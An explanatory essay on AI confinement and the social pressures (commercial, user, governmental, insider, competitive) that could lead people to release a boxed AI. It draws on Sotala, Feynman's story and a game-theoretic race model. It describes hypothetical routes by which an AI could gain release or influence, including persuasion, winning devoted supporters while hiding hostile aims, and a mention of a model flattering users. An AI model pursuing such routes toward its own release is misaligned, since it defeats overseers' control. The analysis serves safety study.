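# Why the people in charge of a confined AI might let it out

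## What confinement is, and why it depends on the people in charge

AI confinement, also called containment or boxing, means limiting from outside what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach, whom it can affect and what it may do. For example, a developer might run a new model on computers with no internet connection, let a dozen employees ask it questions, and give it no other way to act. Developers also use training to try to give the AI goals and habits that make it safe without outside limits. They confine it in case the training has failed, or because nobody can yet tell whether it worked.

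An AI confined to answering questions is usually called an oracle. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks). They counted oracles among the more promising ideas for the medium term, but warned that "take no actions" is surprisingly hard to define and that an oracle could still give flawed advice.

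People operate every confinement. The guards, such as engineers with administrator rights, run it from day to day and can keep or lift it. They answer to the principals, such as executives, boards, investors and governments. A principal can order a guard to lift a limit that the guard would rather keep, and a guard can lift one without the principal's knowledge.

A release is a human decision to lift some or all of the limits on an AI, such as when an engineer connects a model to the internet because the board has approved it. An escape is an AI getting past its limits without permission, for example by reaching the internet through a fault that nobody knew about.

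### Degrees of release

Developers usually lift limits a few at a time, and they can stop at any of several points.

- Selected testers: before launching its model GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts access so that they could look for dangers.
- Public access behind safeguards: OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone with an account in November 2022. The model stayed on the company's computers, and the company had trained it to refuse some requests.
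- Access to tools and the internet: in March 2023 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT browse the web and call on other companies' services through plugins, at first for a small group of users.
- Action without approval: Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code by default waits for the user's consent before it runs most commands, and it has a setting that switches those requests off.
- Open weights: in July 2023 Meta put the weights of its Llama 2 models (the numbers that training produces, and that make a model what it is) online for download. Anyone who had them could run and alter the models on their own machines.

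These degrees don't fall in a strict order, because both who can reach the AI and what it can do matter. A company can let five trusted customers run an AI without approval while the public gets only a chat window. It also matters whether the developer can reverse a decision. It can end a test, close a public service or disconnect a tool, but it can't recall weights that strangers have copied.

### Where the idea came from

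The term "confinement" comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973), a computer scientist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program could stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Cutting the program off from every other program would be enough, but he judged that rule quite impractical. Under any weaker rule, the customer has to trust some part of the system.

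Two of Lampson's remarks carry over to AI. He wrote that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes when a program runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. He also noted that full enforcement might cost a lot, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could have a cheaper version. So even in 1973, how strict confinement was depended partly on what somebody would pay for. One large difference is that Lampson's customer pays for the confinement and gets the protection, while an AI developer loses some use of its own product and much of the protection goes to outsiders.

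Later writers considered how to confine dangerous minds, rather than how to stop data from leaking. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in the 1980s that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge disagreed in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought confinement was intrinsically impractical because a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would eventually get out.

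In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the idea of a "leakproof" virtual world, in which people could watch an AI before deciding whether to let it into ours. But he noted that for an AI to be useful or even interesting, "it must have some effects on us" (quoted by Sotala and Yampolskiy), and that merely observing it lets information out. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom went through many possible precautions for oracles and the problems with each. Sotala and Yampolskiy later reported in their survey something like a consensus that outside constraints might work for a while on less advanced AGI but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. They still thought confinement was worth having as a first line of defence.

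### A box that works, and people who open it

Nearly all of that debate concerned whether the confinement would hold. Sotala and Yampolskiy, whose survey first circulated in 2013, also asked whether an AI's owners would keep it confined, and answered in a section titled "Oracles are likely to be released". An AI free to act could serve its creators better than an oracle, which only answers questions, so every limit deprives its owners of some benefit.

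Kaj Sotala made the point more directly in a 2016 blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, writing that confinement assumes the people who build an AI want to keep it confined. He developed the argument in a 2018 book chapter, which is also available in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024). In the chapter, he distinguishes a technical challenge from a social one. The technical challenge is to build a confinement that holds and still lets useful information through. The social challenge is that those in charge may have reasons to relax or drop the limits, even where keeping them is technically feasible. Confinement succeeds only if both challenges are met.

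The chance that an AI stays confined is the chance that the technology holds, multiplied by the chance that people keep using it, given that it holds. If the technology is perfect, the first chance is 1, so the chance of confinement equals the chance that people keep using the technology, which engineering alone doesn't determine.

Any lock depends on the people who control it, but most things locked away for safety earn those people little. Companies, by contrast, build an AI to use it, and the abilities that make it dangerous enough to confine are often the same ones that make it useful.

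### Reasons for voluntary release

The 2013 survey named speed and competition, desperation, and moral or aesthetic preference as reasons to free an oracle. Sotala's 2016 post added confidence that the AI is safe, and his chapter added crime and terrorism. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, gives the resulting list of five:

- economic benefit or competitive pressure
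- criminal or terrorist reasons
- ethical or philosophical reasons
- confidence in the AI's safety
- desperate circumstances, such as being close to death

A company may hand its AI more of the business because rivals do the same. A designer may come to see the AI as something like a child that deserves its freedom. Researchers may believe that their system is too weak to do harm, or that they have aligned it, meaning that its goals fit what people want. Someone facing near-certain death may release a dangerous AI for even a small chance that it will save them.

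For criminals, the AI's independence is itself the attraction. Sotala draws on the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argued in 2017 that a person could set up an autonomous agent with a broad aim such as making a profit. If the agent then committed a crime on its own initiative, prosecutors might be able to charge the person with nothing worse than recklessness. LoPucki saw a similar attraction for terrorists, who risk their own lives when they plan a bombing but would risk only the resources spent on an attack run by an autonomous agent. Sotala expects most terrorist groups to stop short of destroying the world, but he names some eco-terrorists and apocalyptic religious groups as possible exceptions. The guards at a cautious laboratory seem unlikely to have this motive. It matters more if somebody else builds a comparable AI or gets a copy.

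Sotala also describes a case in which the AI stays confined but is effectively in control, because people no longer overrule its advice.

The classification comes from reasoning about motives, with a few examples from finance and the military. It includes no estimate of how often each motive would lead someone to release the AI. It also grew twice in five years, which suggests it may be incomplete.

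### Why one route is enough

Critics of AI risk often object that the feared outcome is improbable because it requires a long chain of uncertain events, in which the AI escapes, then becomes powerful, then avoids detection. Sotala replies that the argument for risk is disjunctive at many points, meaning that any one of several possibilities is enough. His chapter diagrams the routes to autonomy with OR gates, which safety engineers use to represent failures that any single cause can produce.

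Suppose there are five independent routes to release, each with a 10% chance of succeeding over some period. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so even an AI in a perfect box would have a 41% chance of being released. Closing one route completely would lower that chance only to 34%, which is why Sotala insists that blocking a single route isn't enough.

The 10% figure is invented, and the routes are probably not independent, because the same circumstances can encourage several kinds of release. A developer with a weak safety culture is more likely to give way to a competitor and also more likely to trust its AI too soon. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, with a 2% chance of release by each route, that the other half are lax, with an 18% chance, and that the routes are independent within each group. The average chance for each route is still 10%, but the chance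 of at least one release falls from 41% to about 36%, because the successes are concentrated among the lax developers. The chance could be as low as 10% if all five routes always succeeded or failed together, or as high as 50% if no two ever succeeded together.

So positive correlation lowers the total, provided that the 10% for each route already takes everything into account. If somebody estimated each pressure as though it acted alone, but competition also makes researchers more willing to believe that their AI is safe, then the 10% for confidence is too low and the true total could exceed 41%. Pressures can also combine in a single decision, which a calculation with five separate routes leaves out. A board might resist either a commercial argument or a reassuring safety report alone, but give way when both arrive in the same month.

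The figure also measures release, which need not be a disaster. In Sotala's chapter, a catastrophe requires an AI that is capable of great harm and whose actions go against human values. Both conditions must hold, so the critics' point about chains still applies to them.

An AI might also argue for its own release, which would strengthen any of these pressures already at work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. It had no advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. The people it persuaded were members of the public, not guards.

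### Why one careful group is not enough

Sotala points out that even if a cautious team builds an AI and confines it successfully, this may be of limited benefit once another group builds one and deliberately releases it. If there are many AIs, confinement has to work for every one of them, and everyone who runs one has to think confinement is worthwhile.

The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will keep their AIs confined. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of doing so, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 35%. Confinement can also increase the number of developers whose decisions matter because, as Sotala observes, a team that holds back the first powerful AI gives other projects time to catch up.

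One reply, which Sotala himself allows, is that AI systems aligned with human values might help defend against those that are not. Another comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested that the first team to build an oracle that worked like a calculator, with no aims of its own, could use it to become powerful enough to keep other AGIs from being built. Either plan might let one careful group protect everyone else, but both require the group to use its AI in the world, and the more protection the group wants, the more the confined system has to do.

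## How a useful confined AI creates demand for its release

On 15 June 2001, the computer engineer Carl Feynman explained on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, how such an AI could leave its box even if everyone distrusted it. He was answering Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, who had imagined spending half an hour in the box with the AI, carrying no key and ready to shoot its processor. Feynman agreed that an AI is easy to hold if nobody ever means to let it out, but he wrote that a useful jail also has to open, and that somebody has to decide when.

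In his story, the AI gives each of five visitors a gift. The first gets stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second gets advice that reconciles her with her estranged husband. The third gets a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The fourth gets spiritual insights and uses them to start a mass movement, and the fifth gets the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI is always nice and never asks to leave.

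Then the visitors return with requests. The billionaire offers $5 billion if the AI can run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to correspond with it about further theorems. The guru's followers demand personal counselling and threaten a peaceful vigil on the guard's lawn. The pharmacologist asks for a brain scanner, a chemistry laboratory and patients. If the guard refuses them all, Feynman asks whether the board of directors will refuse too, or the system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape, or the crowd on the lawn, or the government. So the guard gives in, and before long the AI has billions of dollars, many followers and the trust of thousands of people. By then, nobody can do anything about it if the AI isn't as nice as it seemed.

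Feynman argued from three premises: an AI is worth keeping only if it provides some output, every benefit leaves somebody who would gain from more access, and some of those people can influence, replace or bypass whoever controls the limits. If these hold, the pressure for release grows as the AI becomes more useful, even if the AI manipulates no one. Feynman thought it probably could manipulate people, but he left that out because some of his readers doubted it. He concluded that people should build an AI to be friendly, which today's researchers would call aligned, instead of building it without that aim and relying on confinement.

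The pressure is also equally strong whether or not the AI is safe. A friendly AI and a hostile one biding its time could both hand over the pill, and the same patients would want more. A guard who gives in to the patients has learned that the AI is useful but nothing about what it will do once free.

### Whether people can have the benefits without the release

The first premise has exceptions. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia hold the world's known stocks of the smallpox virus for research. The public doesn't demand the virus's release, because nobody outside the laboratories would gain from having it. A developer could keep a dangerous AI for study in the same way. But the more the researchers learned from it, the more people would want to use what they learned.

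The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a person who wants what an AI can produce doesn't necessarily need the AI to be free. Each of Feynman's visitors could have got much of what they asked for through an intermediary.

| Gift | Request | A way to meet it with the box closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stock tips | Let the AI run a fund | Human traders place the orders it recommends |
| Marital advice | Telephone counselling | Counsellors describe cases to it and pass on its advice |
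| A proof | Correspondence on further theorems | Guards send in written questions and publish the answers |
| Spiritual insight | Counselling for followers | The guru keeps visiting and teaches what he learns |
| Formula for a pill | Scanner, laboratory and patients | Chemists make the drug and doctors run the trials |

Each of these arrangements puts a person between the AI and the world. That person costs money and works slowly, which matters a lot to a fund that trades against faster rivals. They also provide protection only if they can judge what they are passing on. A trader who places every recommended order without understanding it only delays the AI's trades and has given it control of the fund.

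How far intermediaries can replace releasing the AI depends on how easily people can check its output. Testing a drug takes years of trials. Investors can test a stock tip by waiting, but a run of good tips doesn't rule out a ruinous one later. It's unclear how anyone would test a spiritual insight. Mathematics is the easiest case, because a computer can check a proof without anyone having to trust its source.

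On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted the third visitor's gift, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on his website. He credited the crucial steps to Claude, the company's AI model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released code instead of a version for human readers. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of an argument.

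A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the same statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checking programs, some by outside contributors, then accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert export so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Bloomberg that he had also verified the work on his own computer, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*.

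That is strong evidence that the proof is right, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, won't consider a prize until at least two years after publication. People who had no access to Alpöge's working sessions with Claude can now rely on the result, and could do so even if they thought Claude was hostile.

They don't yet have an explanation. Alpöge wrote that he was not expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". A formal check also covers only what is in the code. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had found that the two did not match, though Hansen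 thought the Lean code did solve the problem. People who want to know why a theorem is true, and not just whether it is, will still have questions after the answer is published, and the obvious way to get them answered is to ask the model.

### Who asked for access in the autumn of 2026

The Riemann proof is a poor test of Feynman's prediction because Alpöge may have used a version of Claude that anybody could buy. His announcement did not specify the version, as International Business Times pointed out in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A clearer case came in August, when an unreleased research version of Claude failed to solve the same problem but improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant solutions of Riemann's equation lie where he predicted, and the model raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic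 wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the technique to lead to a full proof.

In a much larger case, OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but did not identify them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Some of the proofs came with Lean code, while others had no formal check and may contain errors. OpenAI did not name or release the model. It may have withheld the model for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished work or the cost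 of running it, rather than for safety.

Feynman's mathematician would have asked to work with the AI. The closest thing to that request came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine prominent mathematicians and mathematical physicists. They formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, and AGMAI says it is unpaid and independent of every AI company. On 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered its survey, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the wider scientific community can't use. If they continued, it asked them to publish the results quickly, with the model's name, the prompts and the cost, and to help pay for the work of understanding the results.

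AGMAI also raised the question of access to the models. Capucci (2026), who welcomed the advice on the social network Mathstodon, summed up part of it as a remark that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the group worried about a two-tier system in which the companies outrun everybody else. Either of the group's remedies would end the inequality, whether companies stopped using the models for research mathematics or let everyone use them.

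A sharper demand followed on 26 October, for the release of a proof rather than a model. OpenAI had announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page argument to five physicists led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before they published it. AGMAI called for its immediate release. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mathstodon, AGMAI wrote that understanding should develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". In November the physicists released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University, a persistent critic of the affair, wrote in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable explanations. Woit disputes that the result amounts to what OpenAI claimed, but the outsiders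 had still used tools they already had as a substitute for both the document and the model that wrote it.

Some physicists may have asked for more. In *Getting Access*, Woit passed on a report that a small group of American theorists, formed at an invitation-only workshop, was arranging preferred access to models and computing power from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also heard that the workshop had closed some sessions to people connected with the companies, because participants feared the companies would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. This is hearsay from an opponent, but if it is accurate, these researchers wanted access partly because others had it. Feynman left out this motive. The AI's existence made none of his visitors worse off, but a theorist whose rivals can use a stronger model is worse off until he can use it too.

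Other mathematicians wanted less of the AI. The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body with a reported 752 members who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, said of the October release, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." AHM (2026) urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already signed an open letter against the companies' rush to solve problems. Feynman's story has only beneficiaries, but a real AI that does people's work for them will also have losers, who may want it kept confined or switched off.

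No campaign for the general release of OpenAI's model is known. That counts somewhat against Feynman's prediction, since a model that could settle hundreds of open problems is about as impressive as his third visitor's AI. But there are few mathematicians, they could already use strong public models, and OpenAI gave them the proofs without being asked. A confined AI that had cured one child but could not treat others would be a fairer test.

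### Users

Protests from ordinary users have forced a developer to reverse a decision at least once. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models, including GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described losing a friend or a confidant. Within about a day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and within a week they had it. He conceded that withdrawing models so suddenly had been a mistake.

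GPT-4o had never been confined, OpenAI had not removed it for being dangerous, and restoring it cost OpenAI little. The episode is evidence of how strongly users were attached to the model and how quickly the company responded. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on people's approval of its answers, and in April 2025 had to undo an update that made it flatter users too much. An AI trained to please customers can gain devoted supporters without planning to.

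OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and this time it kept to the decision despite new complaints. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. A developer can resist such complaints if they come from few users and it has a good replacement to offer, but a company that confined its best model for safety would have no better model to replace it with.

Users also can't ask for something they have never tried. Feynman's crowd forms only after five people have met the AI, so a developer that admits no visitors avoids this pressure, at least until word gets out. Each round of outside testing and each published success shows more people what the AI could do for them if they had access.

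### Boards, staff and investors

A guard can refuse a crowd more easily than he can refuse his employer, but even an employer can find it hard to refuse its staff and investors, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023. The board belonged to a charity that controlled the company, and it had no fiduciary duty to investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him agreed to leave.

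The board did not cite the release of a model as its reason for the dismissal. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. So the dispute was not between people trying to keep an AI confined and people trying to free it. But it does show that a board with legal authority can have little power when the staff can leave together and take the company's value with them. A board that ordered a profitable model confined would depend on those same staff to keep it confined. OpenAI's directors never gave employees a detailed explanation in 2023, so a board that could show its staff a specific danger might do better.

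Boards can also lack the information to refuse a release. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Employees can push for or against release. On the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, a researcher left Anthropic over concerns about safety.

Investors exert a steadier pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in the same week as Alpöge's announcement, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* noted. A private company has relatively few shareholders, and its executives can explain a delay to them in confidence. Once the company is listed, any shareholder can sell as soon as a delay is announced. If a company worth $1 trillion withholds a model and its share price falls by 5%, its shareholders, including employees and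 executives who hold stock, lose $50 billion on paper that day, and nobody's accounts record the harm that withholding the model may have prevented.

Investors could also favour caution, since a disaster caused by a released model would hurt the share price far more than a delay. But the share price reflects only the harm that the company will have to pay for, which excludes most of the harm to strangers, and shareholders can lose no more than their stake even if a catastrophe bankrupts the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This legal form permits them to hold back a model even if the share price falls, but doesn't require it. Anthropic had been listed for only a few days when Alpöge published his proof, so there is no record yet of how it behaves when safety and its share price conflict.

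### Governments

A government can do more than ask, and the clearest example so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department insisted that it be allowed to use the model for every lawful purpose.

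Department officials denied any interest in the two forbidden uses and objected to letting a supplier decide how the armed forces may use what they buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The department had threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. It had also threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the department was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second.

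On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law. At that point Anthropic had kept both limits and was still shut out of defence contracts.

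This dispute closely fits Feynman's pattern, because the department had already used the model, found it valuable and wanted fewer restrictions. The difference is that they were fighting over what an AI may do, and nobody was trying to free one from a sealed computer. Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can withstand a very powerful customer, at least for some months and when the limits it defends are narrow. It is less clear what would have happened if the government had used its power to compel the company, or if no other supplier had been available.

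Governments sometimes want to restrict other people's access to an AI. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British safety testers until an American review was complete, according to reports cited in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier written that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A government that sees an AI as a national asset may keep foreigners out while demanding more access for its own agencies. This confinement protects the country's lead, and its own armed forces may want to lift the limits that matter most for safety.

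### Insiders, thieves and people who want harm

The boards, customers and governments described so far have to change a decision to get the AI released. But anyone who can copy the model's weights, like Feynman's system administrator with the backup tape, can release it without persuading anybody.

People with authorised access have leaked models before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a copy for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. Neither company regarded its model as catastrophically dangerous, and a developer that did would presumably guard it better. But an insider can go unnoticed for a long time. Starting in 2022, Linwei Ding, an engineer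 at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

The number of people with access matters more than how trustworthy the average one is. Suppose 200 people can each copy a model alone, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over five years it is about 63%. If copying the model took two willing people, the yearly chance would fall below 2%, even if two such people could always find each other. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can trust nearly all of its staff and still expect a leak.

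The more useful a confined AI is, the more likely each person in charge is to let it out. Usefulness raises the price buyers would offer, like the billionaire's $5 billion, and gives an idealist better reasons to think the public deserves a copy. Alpöge's case shows how strongly an insider can want to share a result, even when he goes through the proper channels. He messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce his proof, and wrote afterwards, "I just could not live if I waited even longer." He wanted to publish a theorem, which endangered nobody. An employee who felt the same way about a cure, and whose chief executive said no, would have a harder choice.

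People who want to do harm can bribe or threaten somebody with access, or steal that person's credentials. A stolen frontier model needs many specialised chips to run at full scale, so a lone thief would gain less from it than a state or a rich criminal group. But a thief could also post the files online, which would make the model available to everyone who has the chips.

Criminals can also wait for other people to get the model released. If patients, mathematicians and investors persuade a developer to publish a model's weights, criminals get the files on the same day as everyone else, and the developer can no longer turn away suspicious customers.

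## Competition between developers

A company that keeps a useful AI confined gives up some of what the AI could earn. If it has no rivals, it can collect most of that money after the safety work is finished, because the customers will still be waiting. Rivals will take some of those customers in the meantime, and may also take some of the company's engineers and investors. Each month of caution therefore costs a company more when it has rivals, and the amount depends partly on how cautious they are.

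### Why newcomers take more risks

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued from the history of automation that companies would have an economic reason to release an AI, and Sotala later restated the argument. Businesses have automated whatever they could, both to save money and because machines do many jobs better. An AI running a company could take in more information than human managers and decide faster, without office politics. Human approval of each decision is slow and costly, so a company that insists on it will fall behind competitors that give their AIs more freedom to act. Sotala expected this pressure to appear while AIs could do only narrow jobs, and to grow as they became more general.

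An established company may still hesitate, because it has a lot to lose if its AI malfunctions. Sotala thought this would give startups an opportunity. Suppose that handing control to an AI gives a company an even chance of gaining $1 billion or causing $2 billion of damage. A company worth $10 billion would lose $500 million on average and should refuse. A startup worth $10 million would gain $495 million on average, because it can lose only $10 million before it goes bankrupt and leaves its creditors and victims with the rest of the damage.

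Google's behavior largely fits this argument. It had a conversational model called LaMDA before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but let the public try only limited demonstrations. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was already popular, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose. Two months later, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based on LaMDA. Google might have released a chatbot eventually, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT's success convinced it to act sooner.

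Sotala's own example is algorithmic trading, in which programs buy and sell shares without a person approving each order. In 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost $440 million through a software fault. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new trading programme on 1 August, and Knight had updated its software so that its customers could take part from the first day. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server ran a long-disused function and sent out millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

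Even Knight's ruin didn't persuade other firms to put people back in charge of each order, and they went on trading by algorithm. The case is weaker evidence about newcomers, since Knight was an established company. Knight's program also followed fixed rules, unlike a modern AI, and Knight bore most of the loss itself, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI would fall on outsiders.

### A model of the race

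Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety a competitor would give up in order to finish first. They assumed that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins the race outright, and that precautions slow a team down. Keeping the AI confined until the tests are finished would be one such precaution. The model uses these quantities:

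- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill and resources. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ measures how much capability matters. If µ is small, the teams are nearly equal and a small cut in safety can decide the race. If µ is large, skill usually decides it.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
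- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

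Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The equilibrium is s = µ/(en), where the gain and the loss are equal. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

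When each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, stronger teams are more cautious. The equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

When every team has full information, the safety level the leader can choose depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ. It will want to do so only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the value to it of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake.

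In one example, two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and µ and e are both 1. If neither team knows any capability, both choose a safety of 0.5, the stronger team wins by 0.2 to −0.1, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, they choose 0.35 and 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 65%. If each knows both capabilities, the stronger team chooses a safety equal to its lead, 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The stronger team wins in all three cases, but it takes more risk the more the teams know.

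Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger µ. Adding teams raises the risk when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, or when none knows any, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk when µ is large. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

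Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information raises the risk. Learning that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to cut corners. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everything or only their own capability depends on the other quantities. Knowing everything is safer at an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, but more dangerous at an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

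The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single finishing line, whereas real developers release one model after another and can change course when something goes wrong. It also assumes that every team knows how much risk it is taking.

### Enmity without hatred

A developer can have high enmity in this sense without wishing its rivals harm. If it thinks they are careless, it will expect their success to end badly, so losing the race will look almost as bad as a disaster. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The founders could all believe that the world needed a more responsible developer, but each new company also added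 a team to the race. A new team might lower the risk if it were more careful than the others and still won. The model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that teams differ only in capability.

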